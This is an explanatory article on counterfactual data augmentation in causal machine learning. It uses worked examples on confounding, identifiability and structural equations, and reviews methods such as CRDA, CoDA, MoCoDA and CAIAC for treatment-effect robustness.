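# Counterfactual data augmentation for robustness to treatment interventions, and whether outcome invariance can replace it

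## What does it mean for a prediction to hold up when the treatment is changed?

Counterfactual data augmentation is a machine learning technique that adds invented examples to the recorded ones in a model's training data. Each invented example represents a recorded case as it would have turned out under a different condition, such as the same patient on a different dose or the same cow photographed on a beach instead of in a pasture. The hope is that the model will keep predicting well when someone deliberately changes those conditions.

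Making such examples takes a lot of knowledge about how the data arose, and often nobody has it. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, argued that it is enough to use transformations that leave the outcome unchanged, which require much less knowledge. For example, a rotated picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. In a follow-up, Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification*, used the same symmetries more modestly, to narrow the range of effects compatible with the data. Both papers belong to causal inference, the study of what interventions do. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference*, this requires assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying associations.

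### Observing a treatment and setting it

Human birth rates rise and fall with the number of storks, so a stork count helps predict births. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) imagine a politician who asks whether more storks would boost the birth rate. Even an excellent predictor may have no bearing on that question, because it describes how the two numbers vary together when nobody interferes.

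The *treatment*, X, is the input whose effect we want to know, and the *outcome*, Y, is the quantity it may affect. The terms come from medicine, but a treatment can be anything from a dose to a whole image. The effect is harder to estimate when the treatment and outcome share a cause. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are likely to recover anyway. Even if both treatments work equally well, the records will show worse health after the expensive one, because severity of illness influenced both the prescription and the recovery. Severity is a *confounder*. An analyst can correct for it by comparing patients who were equally ill, unless the records leave severity out, in which case it is a *hidden confounder*.

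A *structural causal model* makes this precise. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Here is a small one, where C, N1, N2 and NY are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

X1 = C + N1

X2 = C + N2

Y = X1 + C + NY

One could read C as how keen an amateur runner is, X1 as training, X2 as spending on running gear and Y as race performance, all measured from their averages in suitable units. Keenness, which nobody records, leads runners to train more and buy more gear. Keen runners also race better for reasons other than training, such as sleeping and eating properly, which is why C appears in the equation for Y. Gear does not affect performance, so X2 does not appear in that equation.

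An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equations for the treatment with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If a coach dictates both training and spending, then X1 and X2 no longer depend on C, while Y still equals X1 + C + NY. Averaged over runners, Y is then simply X1. This average is the *outcome function*, f:

f(x) = E[Y | do(X = x)]

In the example f(x1, x2) = x1, so the true effect is the pair of coefficients (1, 0). Akbar and co-authors call f(x) the *average treatment effect*, although many textbooks use that name only for the difference in average outcome between two treatments. A *soft intervention* changes the rule that produces the treatment without fixing the treatment at one value, as when a coach adds a random number of training hours to each runner's usual schedule.

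### One runner, or all of them

An intervention question is about a population, while a *counterfactual* question is about one unit we already know something about. Suppose a runner has X1 = 1, X2 = 1 and Y = 3, and we ask what her result would have been with average training, X1 = 0. Her recorded numbers imply that C + NY was 2 for her, since 3 = 1 + 2. Keeping that sum fixed and setting X1 to 0 gives a result of 2. If we instead set everyone's X1 to 0, the average result is 0. The answers differ because this runner is evidently keener or luckier than most, and her counterfactual result is calculated from her own C + NY, whereas the intervention result is an average over everyone.

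Counterfactuals are also harder to learn about, and no experiment can fully determine them. Suppose that in a perfect randomised trial half the patients recover on a drug and half recover on a placebo. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill and harm every patient who would have recovered. The trial results are identical either way, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second. According to a short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials can supply interventional quantities, while counterfactual ones need structural equations or at least some of their properties. The running example used the equation for Y to infer the noise from what happened, and then to recompute Y with the treatment changed.

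The outcome function f is an interventional quantity, so a method for learning f loses less by avoiding counterfactuals than it might seem to.

### What ordinary regression finds

*Ordinary regression* picks the predictor with the smallest average error on the observed data. Machine-learning papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. In the running example it needs only variances and covariances:

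- Var(X1) = Var(X2) = 2, and Cov(X1, X2) = 1, because C is the only thing they share.
- Cov(X1, Y) = Var(X1) + Cov(X1, C) = 2 + 1 = 3.
- Cov(X2, Y) = Cov(X2, X1) + Cov(X2, C) = 1 + 1 = 2.

The least-squares coefficients b1 and b2 solve

2·b1 + b2 = 3

b1 + 2·b2 = 2

which gives b1 = 4/3 and b2 = 1/3. Regression overstates the value of training by a third and credits running gear with an effect it does not have. X2 is a *spurious feature*: it predicts the outcome through confounding and has no effect of its own.

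Regression is the right way to forecast for someone who only watches the runners. It adds the best linear guess of C from the two observed inputs, (X1 + X2)/3, to the true effect, X1. This example is a special case of the general linear model in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues, 2022), where the regression coefficients always equal the causal coefficients plus a confounding term, which here is (1/3, 1/3).

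They also note that observational data cannot separate the two parts. Suppose the variables in the example are normally distributed, and consider a second world with no confounding, where Y = (4/3)·X1 + (1/3)·X2 plus independent noise of variance 4/3. The joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y is exactly the same in both worlds, but in the second, buying gear really does make people faster.

How bad is the regression answer, then, if someone starts setting the treatment? The usual yardstick begins with the *causal risk*: the average error of a predictor h when the treatment follows its original distribution but is independent of the confounder. Even f has some error under those conditions, because C and NY still move the outcome around. Subtracting it leaves the *causal excess risk*. For squared error,

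causal excess risk of h = E[(h(X) − f(X))²]

with the average taken over the original treatment distribution. The formula is this simple because, once X is independent of C and NY, the error splits into the gap between f and h and an unrelated noise term, and the cross-product between them averages to zero.

For the regression predictor, the gap is (X1 + X2)/3. The variance of X1 + X2 is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the causal excess risk is 6/9 = 2/3. Since f itself has a causal risk of 2 (the variance of C + NY), regression has a causal risk of 8/3. On the observed data, regression has the lower average squared error, 4/3 compared with 2 for f. Exploiting the confounder therefore reduces the error by 2/3 on the observed data and increases it by the same amount under intervention. These two amounts are always equal in the linear model of Vankadara and colleagues, as follows from their formulas for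 the two risks.

### Why more data does not help

With a finite sample, the estimated coefficients also vary around (4/3, 1/3). In the normally distributed version of the example, this variation adds roughly 8/(3n) to the expected causal excess risk, where n is the number of runners. The added risk is about 0.03 at n = 100 and nearly zero at n = 10,000, while the other 0.67 of the excess risk stays the same.

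The 2026 paper by Akbar and colleagues describes reducing finite-sample variance as the standard use of data augmentation. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes augmentation as applying random, controlled perturbations to produce further plausible data points. For example, one photograph labelled "cat" can be rotated and shifted to make twenty, all with the same label. In some tasks the label has to change too. If the label is an outline drawn around a tumour, it must be rotated with the scan. A model trained on the enlarged set is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the original sample.

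Confounding, by contrast, is a property of the distribution that the sample comes from. An analyst who knew that distribution perfectly still could not tell the runners' world from its unconfounded twin. Kaddour and colleagues state the general rule that no amount of data will isolate an effect that is not *identifiable*, meaning that it cannot be computed from the distribution of the observed variables. Any help that augmentation gives with confounding must therefore come from another source, such as knowledge about f used to choose the transformation. In their 2025 experiments, Akbar and colleagues kept the augmented datasets the same size as the originals so that extra samples could not explain the gains.

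### The best predictor in the worst case

Causal excess risk is an average over treatments, but someone who sets treatments may choose unusual ones. In the running example, if a coach fixes the treatment at x, any predictor h has an expected squared error of (f(x) − h(x))² + 2. The outcome function f has an error of 2 at every x. Any predictor that differs from f has a larger error wherever they differ, so its worst-case error is larger. In this worst-case sense, f is the best predictor over all interventions on X within its observed range.

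Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, proved a stronger version. It is enough that one of the possible interventions removes confounding, meaning that it makes the treatment independent of the hidden variables, even if the list doesn't contain every way of fixing X. This holds because interventions on X do not change the remainder Y − f(X), so f has the same error under all of them. Any other predictor has at least that much error under the intervention that removes confounding, so its worst-case error cannot be lower than f's.

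The condition matters, though. Suppose the coach only gets every runner to train s units more than they otherwise would. Keen runners still train more than the others, so X1 remains a good clue to keenness. The regression predictor's error is now 4/3 + s²/9, which stays below 2 until s reaches about 2.45.

| What happens to the treatment | Squared error of f | Squared error of ordinary regression |
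|---|---|---|
| Nothing; observed data | 2 | 4/3 |
| Everyone's X1 rises by 1 | 2 | 13/9 |
| Usual distribution, independent of C | 2 | 8/3 |
| Fixed at X1 = 3, X2 = 3 | 2 | 6 |

Someone who knows that interventions will be small and will preserve the confounding should therefore prefer regression, or something between regression and f. This choice relies on that knowledge being correct. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions can do worse than f when the actual interventions fall outside that set.

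Their results have two further restrictions. First, if interventions push X outside the range seen in training, the data do not determine f there, so a further assumption is needed, such as that f is linear. Second, f may not be identifiable even though it is the best predictor in the worst case. Christiansen and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate assumption, which fails for the runners.

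### When the outcome causes the input

In all of this X causes Y, but in much of machine learning Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image, so the label causes the input. They call predicting a cause from its effect *anticausal*. Diagnosing a disease from a scan is also anticausal, since the disease affects how the organ looks in the scan.

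In an anticausal problem, setting X does not change Y. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine with a built-in barometer. The reading predicts the boiler pressure very well, but if someone breaks the barometer so that it shows zero, the pressure stays the same. The outcome function E[Y | do(X = x)] is therefore constant in x. If X is a scan and Y is a disease, the best predictor over all interventions on X would output the disease's prevalence whatever the scan showed, so it would be perfectly robust but useless to a radiologist.

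To tell whether an image causes its label, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A radiologist's hand-drawn outline would change, so the image causes that label, but a laboratory pathology result would stay the same. The answer can differ even for the same type of image. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on a photographed mole is an effect of the photograph, whereas a biopsy result for the same mole stands in for the disease that shaped the mole's appearance.

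Which relationship stays stable also depends on the direction of causation. When the disease causes the scan's appearance, the way the disease shows up in scans stays stable, but the probability of disease given a scan can change without any change in biology. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of having the disease if half of all patients have it, but only a 50% chance if a tenth do.

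People usually want an anticausal predictor to be robust to changes in the link between the label and the *style* of the input, meaning features such as the background of a photo or the make of a scanner. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to its newest machine, a model can learn to recognise the machine, and that shortcut fails at a hospital that assigns patients differently. The association between disease and scanner differs across the two hospitals, but nobody has intervened to set the scan itself.

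Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the condition a predictor must meet to ignore a nuisance, such as sentiment or film genre, depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the review, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance among cases with the same label. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the association between nuisance and label comes from confounding, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance overall. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a training penalty that enforces one can damage a model that needs the other.

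Their experiments support this. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews selected so that helpfulness matched positive sentiment only 30% of the time. With no penalty, accuracy fell below chance on a test set where the two matched 80% of the time. With the penalty suited to the causal direction, accuracy fell much less. On a task where the label caused the text, the unsuited penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped sentiment adjectives than they were with no penalty.

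Papers on augmentation often report both kinds of robustness under one name. Akbar and colleagues observe that earlier work on counterfactual augmentation has often assumed the anticausal setting, where the average treatment effect is trivial. Their 2025 tests include one where pixels on a laptop screen cause the voltage in a light sensor, and another with coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test. Good results on the coloured digits are evidence that a method is robust to a changed link between label and style, but only weak evidence that it recovers a treatment effect.

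## What must be known to compute a counterfactual example?

Adding a counterfactual example to a training set means supplying an outcome that nobody observed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard method for computing that outcome has three steps: abduction, action and prediction (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*).

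### Infer, change, recompute

Suppose a tomato plant's yield in kilos, Y, depends on its doses of fertiliser, X, like this:

Y = 4 + 2·X + U

Here U has mean 0 and stands for everything else about the plant, such as its soil. Suppose a plant received one dose and yielded 9 kilos, and we want to know what it would have yielded on three doses.

1. Infer the noise (abduction). Since 9 = 4 + 2 + U, this plant has U = 3.
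2. Change the equation (action). Replace whatever rule set the dose with X = 3, and leave the equation for Y alone.
3. Recompute (prediction). The yield is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13.

The average plant on three doses yields 10 kilos, but this one would have yielded 13 because its good soil would be unchanged. If several values of U fit the observation, the first step gives a probability distribution over them, and the last step gives a distribution over yields.

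People who generate data from their own structural model can skip the first step. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) samples each record from a given set of equations and stores the noise values, so it can rerun the equations with the same noise and a different treatment. The results are exact counterfactuals under that model, but they are true of the real world only if the model is also true of it.

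With recorded data, the first step requires the equation for Y, including how U enters it. Suppose the noise multiplies the yield instead, so that Y = (4 + 2·X)·V, where V averages 1. The plant that yielded 9 kilos then has V = 1.5 and would have yielded 15 kilos on three doses. The two equations imply the same average yield at every dose, but their predictions for this plant on three doses differ by 2 kilos.

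### Two coins

A trial could separate those two tomato equations, because the second makes yields more spread out at higher doses. Sometimes no trial can. Let X and U be independent fair coins that land on 0 or 1, and compare two models:

Model A: Y = U

Model B: Y = U XOR X

XOR gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y has probability 1/4, and Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 if X is set to either value. Consider a unit with X = 0 and Y = 0, which must have U = 0 in both models. If X had been 1, Y would have been 0 in model A and 1 in model B. The drug trial described earlier has the same structure, as does a coin-betting game that *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) borrows from Pearl.

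The ambiguity grows with the number of variables. For m separate pairs of this kind, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes 2^m possible models that all agree on what happens when someone fixes any of the variables. Singling out one model typically takes about m further bits of information. Data on other variables can occasionally help. In an example from *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022), a separate dataset about another cause of the same outcome rules out the XOR model. In general, though, nobody can test a structural equation that contains unobserved variables without further untestable assumptions, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out.

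A more powerful model doesn't solve this either. Suppose the grower only uses one or three doses, and U is symmetric around 0. Perhaps rich soil helps a lightly fertilised plant and harms a heavily fertilised one by the same amount, so that U enters with a plus sign at one dose and a minus sign at three. The distribution of yields at each dose is the same as under the first equation, but the 9-kilo plant would now have yielded 7 kilos on three doses instead of 13. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general form of this result. Even if a generative model reproduces every outcome distribution perfectly, relabelling its noise separately for each action can change its counterfactuals without changing any of its predictions.

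### Assumptions that restore an answer

One way out is to assume *additive noise*, meaning that Y = f(X) + U, where U is the same whatever the treatment. The counterfactual outcome at a new treatment x' is then

y' = y + f(x') − f(x)

This amounts to reusing the unit's residual, y − f(x). It requires knowing only U's total contribution, not what U consists of. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that this is the only rule that is exact in every world with additive noise. In other worlds, if f is correct, the rule's average squared error equals the variance of the individual treatment effect. The rule therefore works well when the treatment has about the same effect on every unit, and badly when unrecorded circumstances change that effect. For two-dose tomatoes with a sign flip, its squared error is four times that of predicting the average.

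The same work tested the rule on simulated physical systems, where replaying the same disturbance with a different action gives the true counterfactual. On four simulators, predictions of the average outcome explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, and adding the observed residual raised this to 86–96%. The rule suits short physical movements because the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as when an engine and a current push on a boat. It fails when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command, because the size of the shortfall then depends on the command.

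A weaker assumption, for outcomes that are single numbers, is that Y rises with U at every treatment or falls with U at every treatment. Units then keep their rank across treatments, so a plant that beats 90% of plants on one dose would also have beaten 90% of plants on three doses. The calculation needs only the distribution of outcomes at each treatment, and it gives the right answer for both the additive and the multiplicative tomato equations. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves that this condition identifies the counterfactual when U is also independent of the treatment, and shows by example that independence alone is not enough.

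For categorical outcomes, someone must first choose an order. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses such a condition and describes it as restricting which counterfactuals a model can express. With the two coins, ordering 0 before 1 excludes model B, where Y rises with U when X = 0 and falls with U when X = 1. The assumption therefore implies that X affects no one, although the data are equally compatible with X affecting everyone. Whether ranks stay fixed depends on the subject matter. Assuming that they do would be a poor choice for a drug that cures most patients but triggers an allergy in some of the healthiest. Recent work, such as *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026), looks for conditions that could replace this assumption.

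### Reusing the residual to make training data

Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, turned the additive rule into an augmentation method for tables of numbers, CRDA for short. One of their examples is house prices. A fitted model captures the effect of location and floor area, while the residual captures things nobody recorded, such as a bidding war. With a different garage finish the house would have had a slightly different predicted price, but the bidding war would probably have happened anyway. CRDA therefore invents a house with the other finish and prices it at the new prediction plus the old residual. In full:

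1. Fit a predictor g to the training rows and compute each row's residual, z = y − g(x).
2. Choose which features to change. Exclude any that correlate strongly with the residual, and any that the PC algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of conditional independence, connects to it directly.
3. For each row, multiply some of the remaining features by a random factor between 1 − p and 1 + p. Label the new row x' with g(x') + z.
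4. Use cross-validation to compare models trained with and without the invented rows. Keep the invented rows only if they reduce the error by a statistically significant amount.

The most common settings after tuning were two changed features, p = 0.7 and 1.25 invented rows per real one.

The method's basic statistical assumption is that the residual is independent of the features that change, given the fixed features. The invented rows then follow the same pattern as the real ones. For the labels to be counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, Mohebbi and colleagues add assumptions about the causal graph. In the simplest version, the noise is the only unmeasured direct cause of Y, and no open path connects it to the changed features given the fixed ones. They prove that g then describes outcomes under intervention as well as those in the records. With additive noise, g(x') + z is the unit's counterfactual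 outcome.

They tested CRDA on nine datasets of 768 to 8,192 rows, using a neural network and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Across all datasets and training sizes, CRDA reduced the average squared error on held-out rows by 22.9% for the neural network and 6.4% for XGBoost. The changes at the largest training sizes were as follows.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
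| Parkinson's monitoring | −47.2% | +1.7% |
| Synthetic regression | −42.3% | −4.6% |
| Energy efficiency | −28.3% | −21.0% |
| House prices | −27.0% | −6.5% |
| Concrete strength | −26.9% | −12.2% |
| Satellite images | −19.7% | −5.3% |
| CPU performance | −10.2% | −5.2% |
| Wind power | −5.6% | −1.1% |
| Wine quality | −5.0% | −1.1% |

Other augmentation methods were less reliable than CRDA. On house prices with the neural network, ADA reduced the error by 53%, compared with 42% for CRDA, but on the Parkinson's data it increased the error by 29%, while CRDA reduced it by 48%.

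Mohebbi and colleagues also tried changing the features while keeping the original label. This reduced the neural network's error by 3% on the energy data, compared with 39% for CRDA, and made almost no difference on average on the Parkinson's data. These results are weak evidence about outcome invariance, because there was no reason to think these particular changes leave the outcome unchanged.

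An invented row contains no new measurement, so the gains for flexible models probably come from a steadier fit. That would agree with an experiment on simulated data, where CRDA helped most between about 2,500 and 20,000 samples, which was enough for the first model to learn the main pattern but not enough for it to be accurate already. With linear regression, the safety check rejected the invented rows every time, and forcing them in changed the average error by about 1% at most. Mohebbi and colleagues attribute this to linear regression being too weak a predictor to separate signal from noise. A simpler explanation is that the invented rows scatter around the line that the regression has already found, so refitting returns nearly the same line.

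### What a hidden confounder does to it

The graphical assumptions rule out a hidden common cause of Y and a changed feature. Mohebbi and colleagues explain that such a cause would make the noise depend on the feature. They acknowledge that the PC algorithm can fail when there are hidden confounders, and in the runners example it fails no matter how much data there is.

In that example, unrecorded keenness drives both training (X1) and spending on gear (X2), and regression finds g(x) = (4/3)·x1 + (1/3)·x2. The residual Y − g(X) is uncorrelated with X1 and X2 because g already includes the part of keenness that can be predicted from them. If the variables are normally distributed, the residual is also fully independent of both features. Both therefore pass the screening, and CRDA's statistical assumption holds exactly, although the graphical assumptions do not.

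The earlier runner has X1 = 1, X2 = 1 and Y = 3. Her residual is 3 − 5/3 = 4/3, so CRDA labels the new example g(0, 1) + 4/3 = 5/3, but her result with X1 = 0 would have been 2. The label 5/3 would be correct in the unconfounded world that produces identical data. Training a linear model on such examples gives the coefficients 4/3 and 1/3 again, up to random scatter, and the causal excess risk stays at 2/3.

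The published gains cannot show whether anything like this happened in the nine datasets. The held-out rows came from the same source as the training rows, and on such rows the regression predictor is the best one even when it is causally wrong. The safety check has the same limitation.

With f in place of g, the additive rule gives 3 + f(0, 1) − f(1, 1) = 2, which is correct despite the confounding. But anyone who knows f already has the predictor that the augmentation was supposed to produce. The rule requires only the difference f(x') − f(x), and outcome invariance is the case where that difference is known to be zero even though f itself is unknown.

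### Recovering noise from transitions

Before CRDA, Lu and colleagues used counterfactual augmentation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions lead to the best long-run results. They were interested in medicine, where each patient supplies few records and experimenting is dangerous. Their model is

next state = F(state, action, U)

where U is independent of the state and action. To recover U, they trained three neural networks together. A generator maps a state, an action and some noise to a next state. An encoder works in reverse, estimating all three from the next state. A discriminator tries to distinguish the combinations produced by the encoder from those produced by the generator, and the other two networks learn to defeat it. Feeding the generator the recorded state, the encoder's noise value and a different action then yields a counterfactual transition.

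Lu and colleagues proved that the counterfactual is identifiable if F is smooth and strictly monotonic in U. Many different pairs of F and noise distribution fit the same data, but they all give the same counterfactual, because each puts the counterfactual next state at the same quantile of its distribution as the observed next state has in its own.

But this theorem does not fully cover the method. A quantile argument works for a single number, as *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) makes explicit in its own version of the theorem, whereas Lu and colleagues applied the method to states of 4 and 46 numbers. The encoder also takes only the next state as input, while the proof computes the noise from the earlier state, the action and the next state.

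They first tested their method on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With 50 to 250 short recorded trials, it earned more reward than any of the alternatives, including three established ones. They then used hospital records of 15,656 patients with sepsis, and estimated that the learned treatment policy was better than the physicians'. They concede that only a real-world experiment could verify this estimate. It is also doubtful that the noise is independent here, since physicians may respond to signs of illness that the records omit.

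Later work found that reinforcement learning often doesn't need the true counterfactual. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) judge an action by comparing its score with the scores other actions would have earned under the same random noise. They prove that any structural model with the right transition probabilities gives correct updates on average, provided that its noise terms are independent and its counterfactuals are computed exactly. Among these models, choosing the wrong one affects only how much the updates vary.

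One experiment, in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, recovered the noise by running an image-generating model backwards. The resulting players hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% when an ordinary model generated each alternative from scratch, although the second figure varied greatly between training runs.

Similarly, the individual labels used to learn f can be wrong as long as their distribution is right at each treatment. If half the coins in the earlier example have Y = 0 when X = 0, relabelling them for X = 1 gives half zeros under either model A or model B. A predictor trained on either set learns that the average is 1/2.

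### Generating outcomes for a population

Some methods target that distribution directly. They produce so-called counterfactual outcomes, but these are draws from the outcomes a population would have if everyone received a given treatment, so they answer an interventional question. These methods need measurements of the confounders but no equation for the noise.

*DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) trains generative models this way for a treatment with two options. Its method is *doubly robust*, meaning that it uses two models and only one of them has to be correct. The simplest case is estimating the average outcome if every unit were treated. One model predicts the outcome from the treatment and the measured covariates. The other estimates the *propensity*, the probability that a unit with given covariates receives the treatment. The estimate is the outcome model's average prediction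 under treatment plus a correction based on its errors among treated units, with more weight on units that were unlikely to be treated. These errors average out to zero if the outcome model is correct, and the correction removes the outcome model's bias if the propensities are correct.

*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous and high-dimensional treatments with a framework called ADIGen. Propensities for such treatments are hard to estimate, and dividing by small ones makes results unstable, so ADIGen learns the weights directly.

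Its main theorem bounds how much worse the trained generator is than the best one of its type. Up to constant factors, the bound adds together a term for sample size and model complexity, a term for the cost of enforcing stability across environments, and this product:

(error in the weights)² × (error in the outcome model)²

If both errors are 0.1, the product of their squares is 0.0001, whereas a method using the outcome model alone would have a term of 0.01. The theorem assumes *overlap*, meaning roughly that every treatment of interest was reasonably likely given the covariates. It also assumes that some summary of the covariates and treatment predicts the outcome the same way in every environment. The paper reports no experiments.

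The theorem's numbered conditions do not mention hidden confounding, but the formula ADIGen starts from is valid only if the covariates account for all confounding. In the runners example, suppose training is the treatment and gear is the measured covariate. Even with unlimited data, perfect models and a product of zero, the method will estimate that x1 units of training improve average performance by (4/3)·x1. Ignoring gear would give (3/2)·x1, so adjusting for it removes a third of the bias. Getting the true value, x1, would require a record of how keen each runner is.

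## What can be generated from a causal graph alone?

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. For the tomato plants, one arrow runs from fertiliser to yield and another from the unrecorded noise to yield. This graph shows that fertiliser can affect yield, but not whether or how much it helps, or how yield depends on the soil. The graph alone is therefore not enough to work out what a particular plant would have yielded on another dose.

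Missing arrows are more useful. In the two-coin example, no experiment could distinguish model A, where Y = U, from model B, where Y = U XOR X. A graph with no arrow from X to Y rules out model B, so we can conclude without an equation that every unit would have had the same outcome with the other value of X. Much graph-based augmentation likewise reuses recorded values wherever an arrow is missing.

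### An arm and a mug

The idea is most developed in robotics, where data are expensive and a scene with several objects has far more possible arrangements than anyone can record. Suppose a robot arm and a mug can both move along the same line on a table, and the recordings include these moments, with positions in centimetres:

| Recording | Arm | Mug | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 15 | 60 → 60 | No |
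| 2 | 30 → 25 | 80 → 80 | No |
| 3 | 58 → 63 | 60 → 63 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 → 45 | 12 → 12 | No |

In recording 1, the arm would have moved the same way if the mug had been at 80. Combining the arm from recording 1 with the mug from recording 2 therefore makes a valid new example, although nobody saw that arrangement.

Combining the arm from recording 1 with the mug from recording 3 does not work, because the mug slides 3 cm while the arm is about 50 cm away. Combining that arm with the mug from recording 4 does not work either, because the arm would pass through a mug that stays still. This collision is easy to overlook, since the arm and the mug are well apart in both source recordings.

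### CoDA: swap, then check

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) turned this idea into an algorithm called CoDA in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. CoDA uses *local* graphs, each covering only some states and actions. While the arm and the mug are far apart, the local graph has no arrow between them. A graph of the whole task would be little help because it must include an arrow between them, since the arm can push the mug at some point.

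CoDA starts with two recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

1. Find the local graph for each transition, using a function called a *mask* that lists which parts of the scene affect which.
2. Choose a part that is disconnected from the rest in both graphs.
3. Copy that part's state, action and next state from one transition into the other.
4. Apply the mask to the new combination, and discard it if the part is no longer disconnected.

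Step 2 prevents the sliding mug, and step 4 catches the collision.

If n transitions all split into the same m parts, there are n^m possible combinations, so 1,000 recorded transitions of three separate objects give a billion. The combinations show the objects in many more arrangements but add no information about how any single object moves.

CoDA needs someone to divide the scene into objects beforehand. It also assumes that the noise affecting each object is independent, and that each object obeys the same equations in both recordings and in the new combination. Pitis and colleagues illustrate the last condition with two rooms, one icy and one dry. The floor never changes within either room, so it seems to have no influence on how things move, but copying a skid from the icy room into the dry one would create a false example.

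The arm's half of a swapped example is a true counterfactual because it keeps the noise from its own recording, but the other half may not be. If the mug were a wind-up toy that moved at random, the swap would show something a toy at 80 might do, which need not be what this toy would have done there. As with the relabelled coins, such examples are good enough for learning how these toys behave on average.

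In a simulated game of Pong, CoDA swapped the two paddles and the ball between recordings. With 25,000 real transitions, adding an equal number of swapped ones raised the average success score from 13 to 44. With 250,000, the score rose from 78 to 85. Pitis and colleagues judged the benefit about equal to that of doubling the real data. CoDA also roughly halved the experience needed in two simulated robot tasks, using a hand-written mask that treated objects more than 10 cm apart as separate. In another game, with bouncing shapes, the true mask did better than a learned one.

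### MoCoDA: objects that share a cause

Copying requires the parts to be completely disconnected. Suppose a robot uses a long hook to sweep two boxes across a table. If the hook can move both boxes, CoDA cannot separate either from the rest of the scene, even if they are far apart. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by predicting the next state instead of copying it.

1. Invent new states and actions in which each object's direct causes form a familiar combination. The hook, the command and the first box must be arranged roughly as in some recording, and so must the hook, the command and the second box. The positions of the two boxes relative to each other can be new.
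2. Predict the next state with a learned model in which each object depends only on its direct causes.
3. Train the robot's controller on the invented transitions, usually together with the recorded ones.

The graph therefore also indicates where the learned model is likely to be reliable. Pitis and colleagues derived a bound on how much data such a model needs when the number of states is finite. If a scene always splits into two parts of equal size, and an ordinary model needs about 1,000,000 samples, the bound for the graph-based model is about 4,000, up to constant factors.

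For the hook task, the training data showed an expert sweeping exactly one box to the side of the table, while the test required sweeping both. A controller trained on the recordings alone succeeded 0.7% of the time. MoCoDA raised this to 39%, and to 84% when the researchers also rebalanced the generated data to cover the possible box positions evenly. Success was only 26% with the same rebalancing but a prediction model that ignored the graph. Each method had only three training runs, but the differences between methods are much larger than the variation between runs.

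MoCoDA samples entire new transitions and never infers the noise in a recorded one. Despite its name, it therefore does not compute counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge.

### CAIAC: measuring what the robot can influence

In practice someone has to supply the mask or learn it from data, and learning every arrow is hard. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, therefore estimated only the arrows from the robot's action to each object. Their method, CAIAC, calculates the following for object j in state s:

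influence = average over actions a of KL( P(next state of j | s, a) ‖ P(next state of j | s) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are identical. Here it compares a prediction that uses the action with one that averages over all possible actions. If the arm is far from the mug, knowing the action does not change the prediction for the mug, so the mug's influence score is about zero. CAIAC estimates this score with a neural network and 64 random actions. If an object's score is below a threshold, CAIAC can replace its state and next state with those from another recording where the object's score was also low.

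CAIAC assumes that objects do not affect one another and that no unobserved variables matter. It also leaves out CoDA's final check, because the learned influence measure may be wrong about unfamiliar arrangements. It could therefore produce the collision between the arm in recording 1 and the mug in recording 4. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept a small fraction of such errors. To measure how common these errors were, the researchers put a simulator into each invented starting state and replayed the actions. The results agreed with most of CAIAC's examples but disagreed with most of those that CoDA made using a learned mask.

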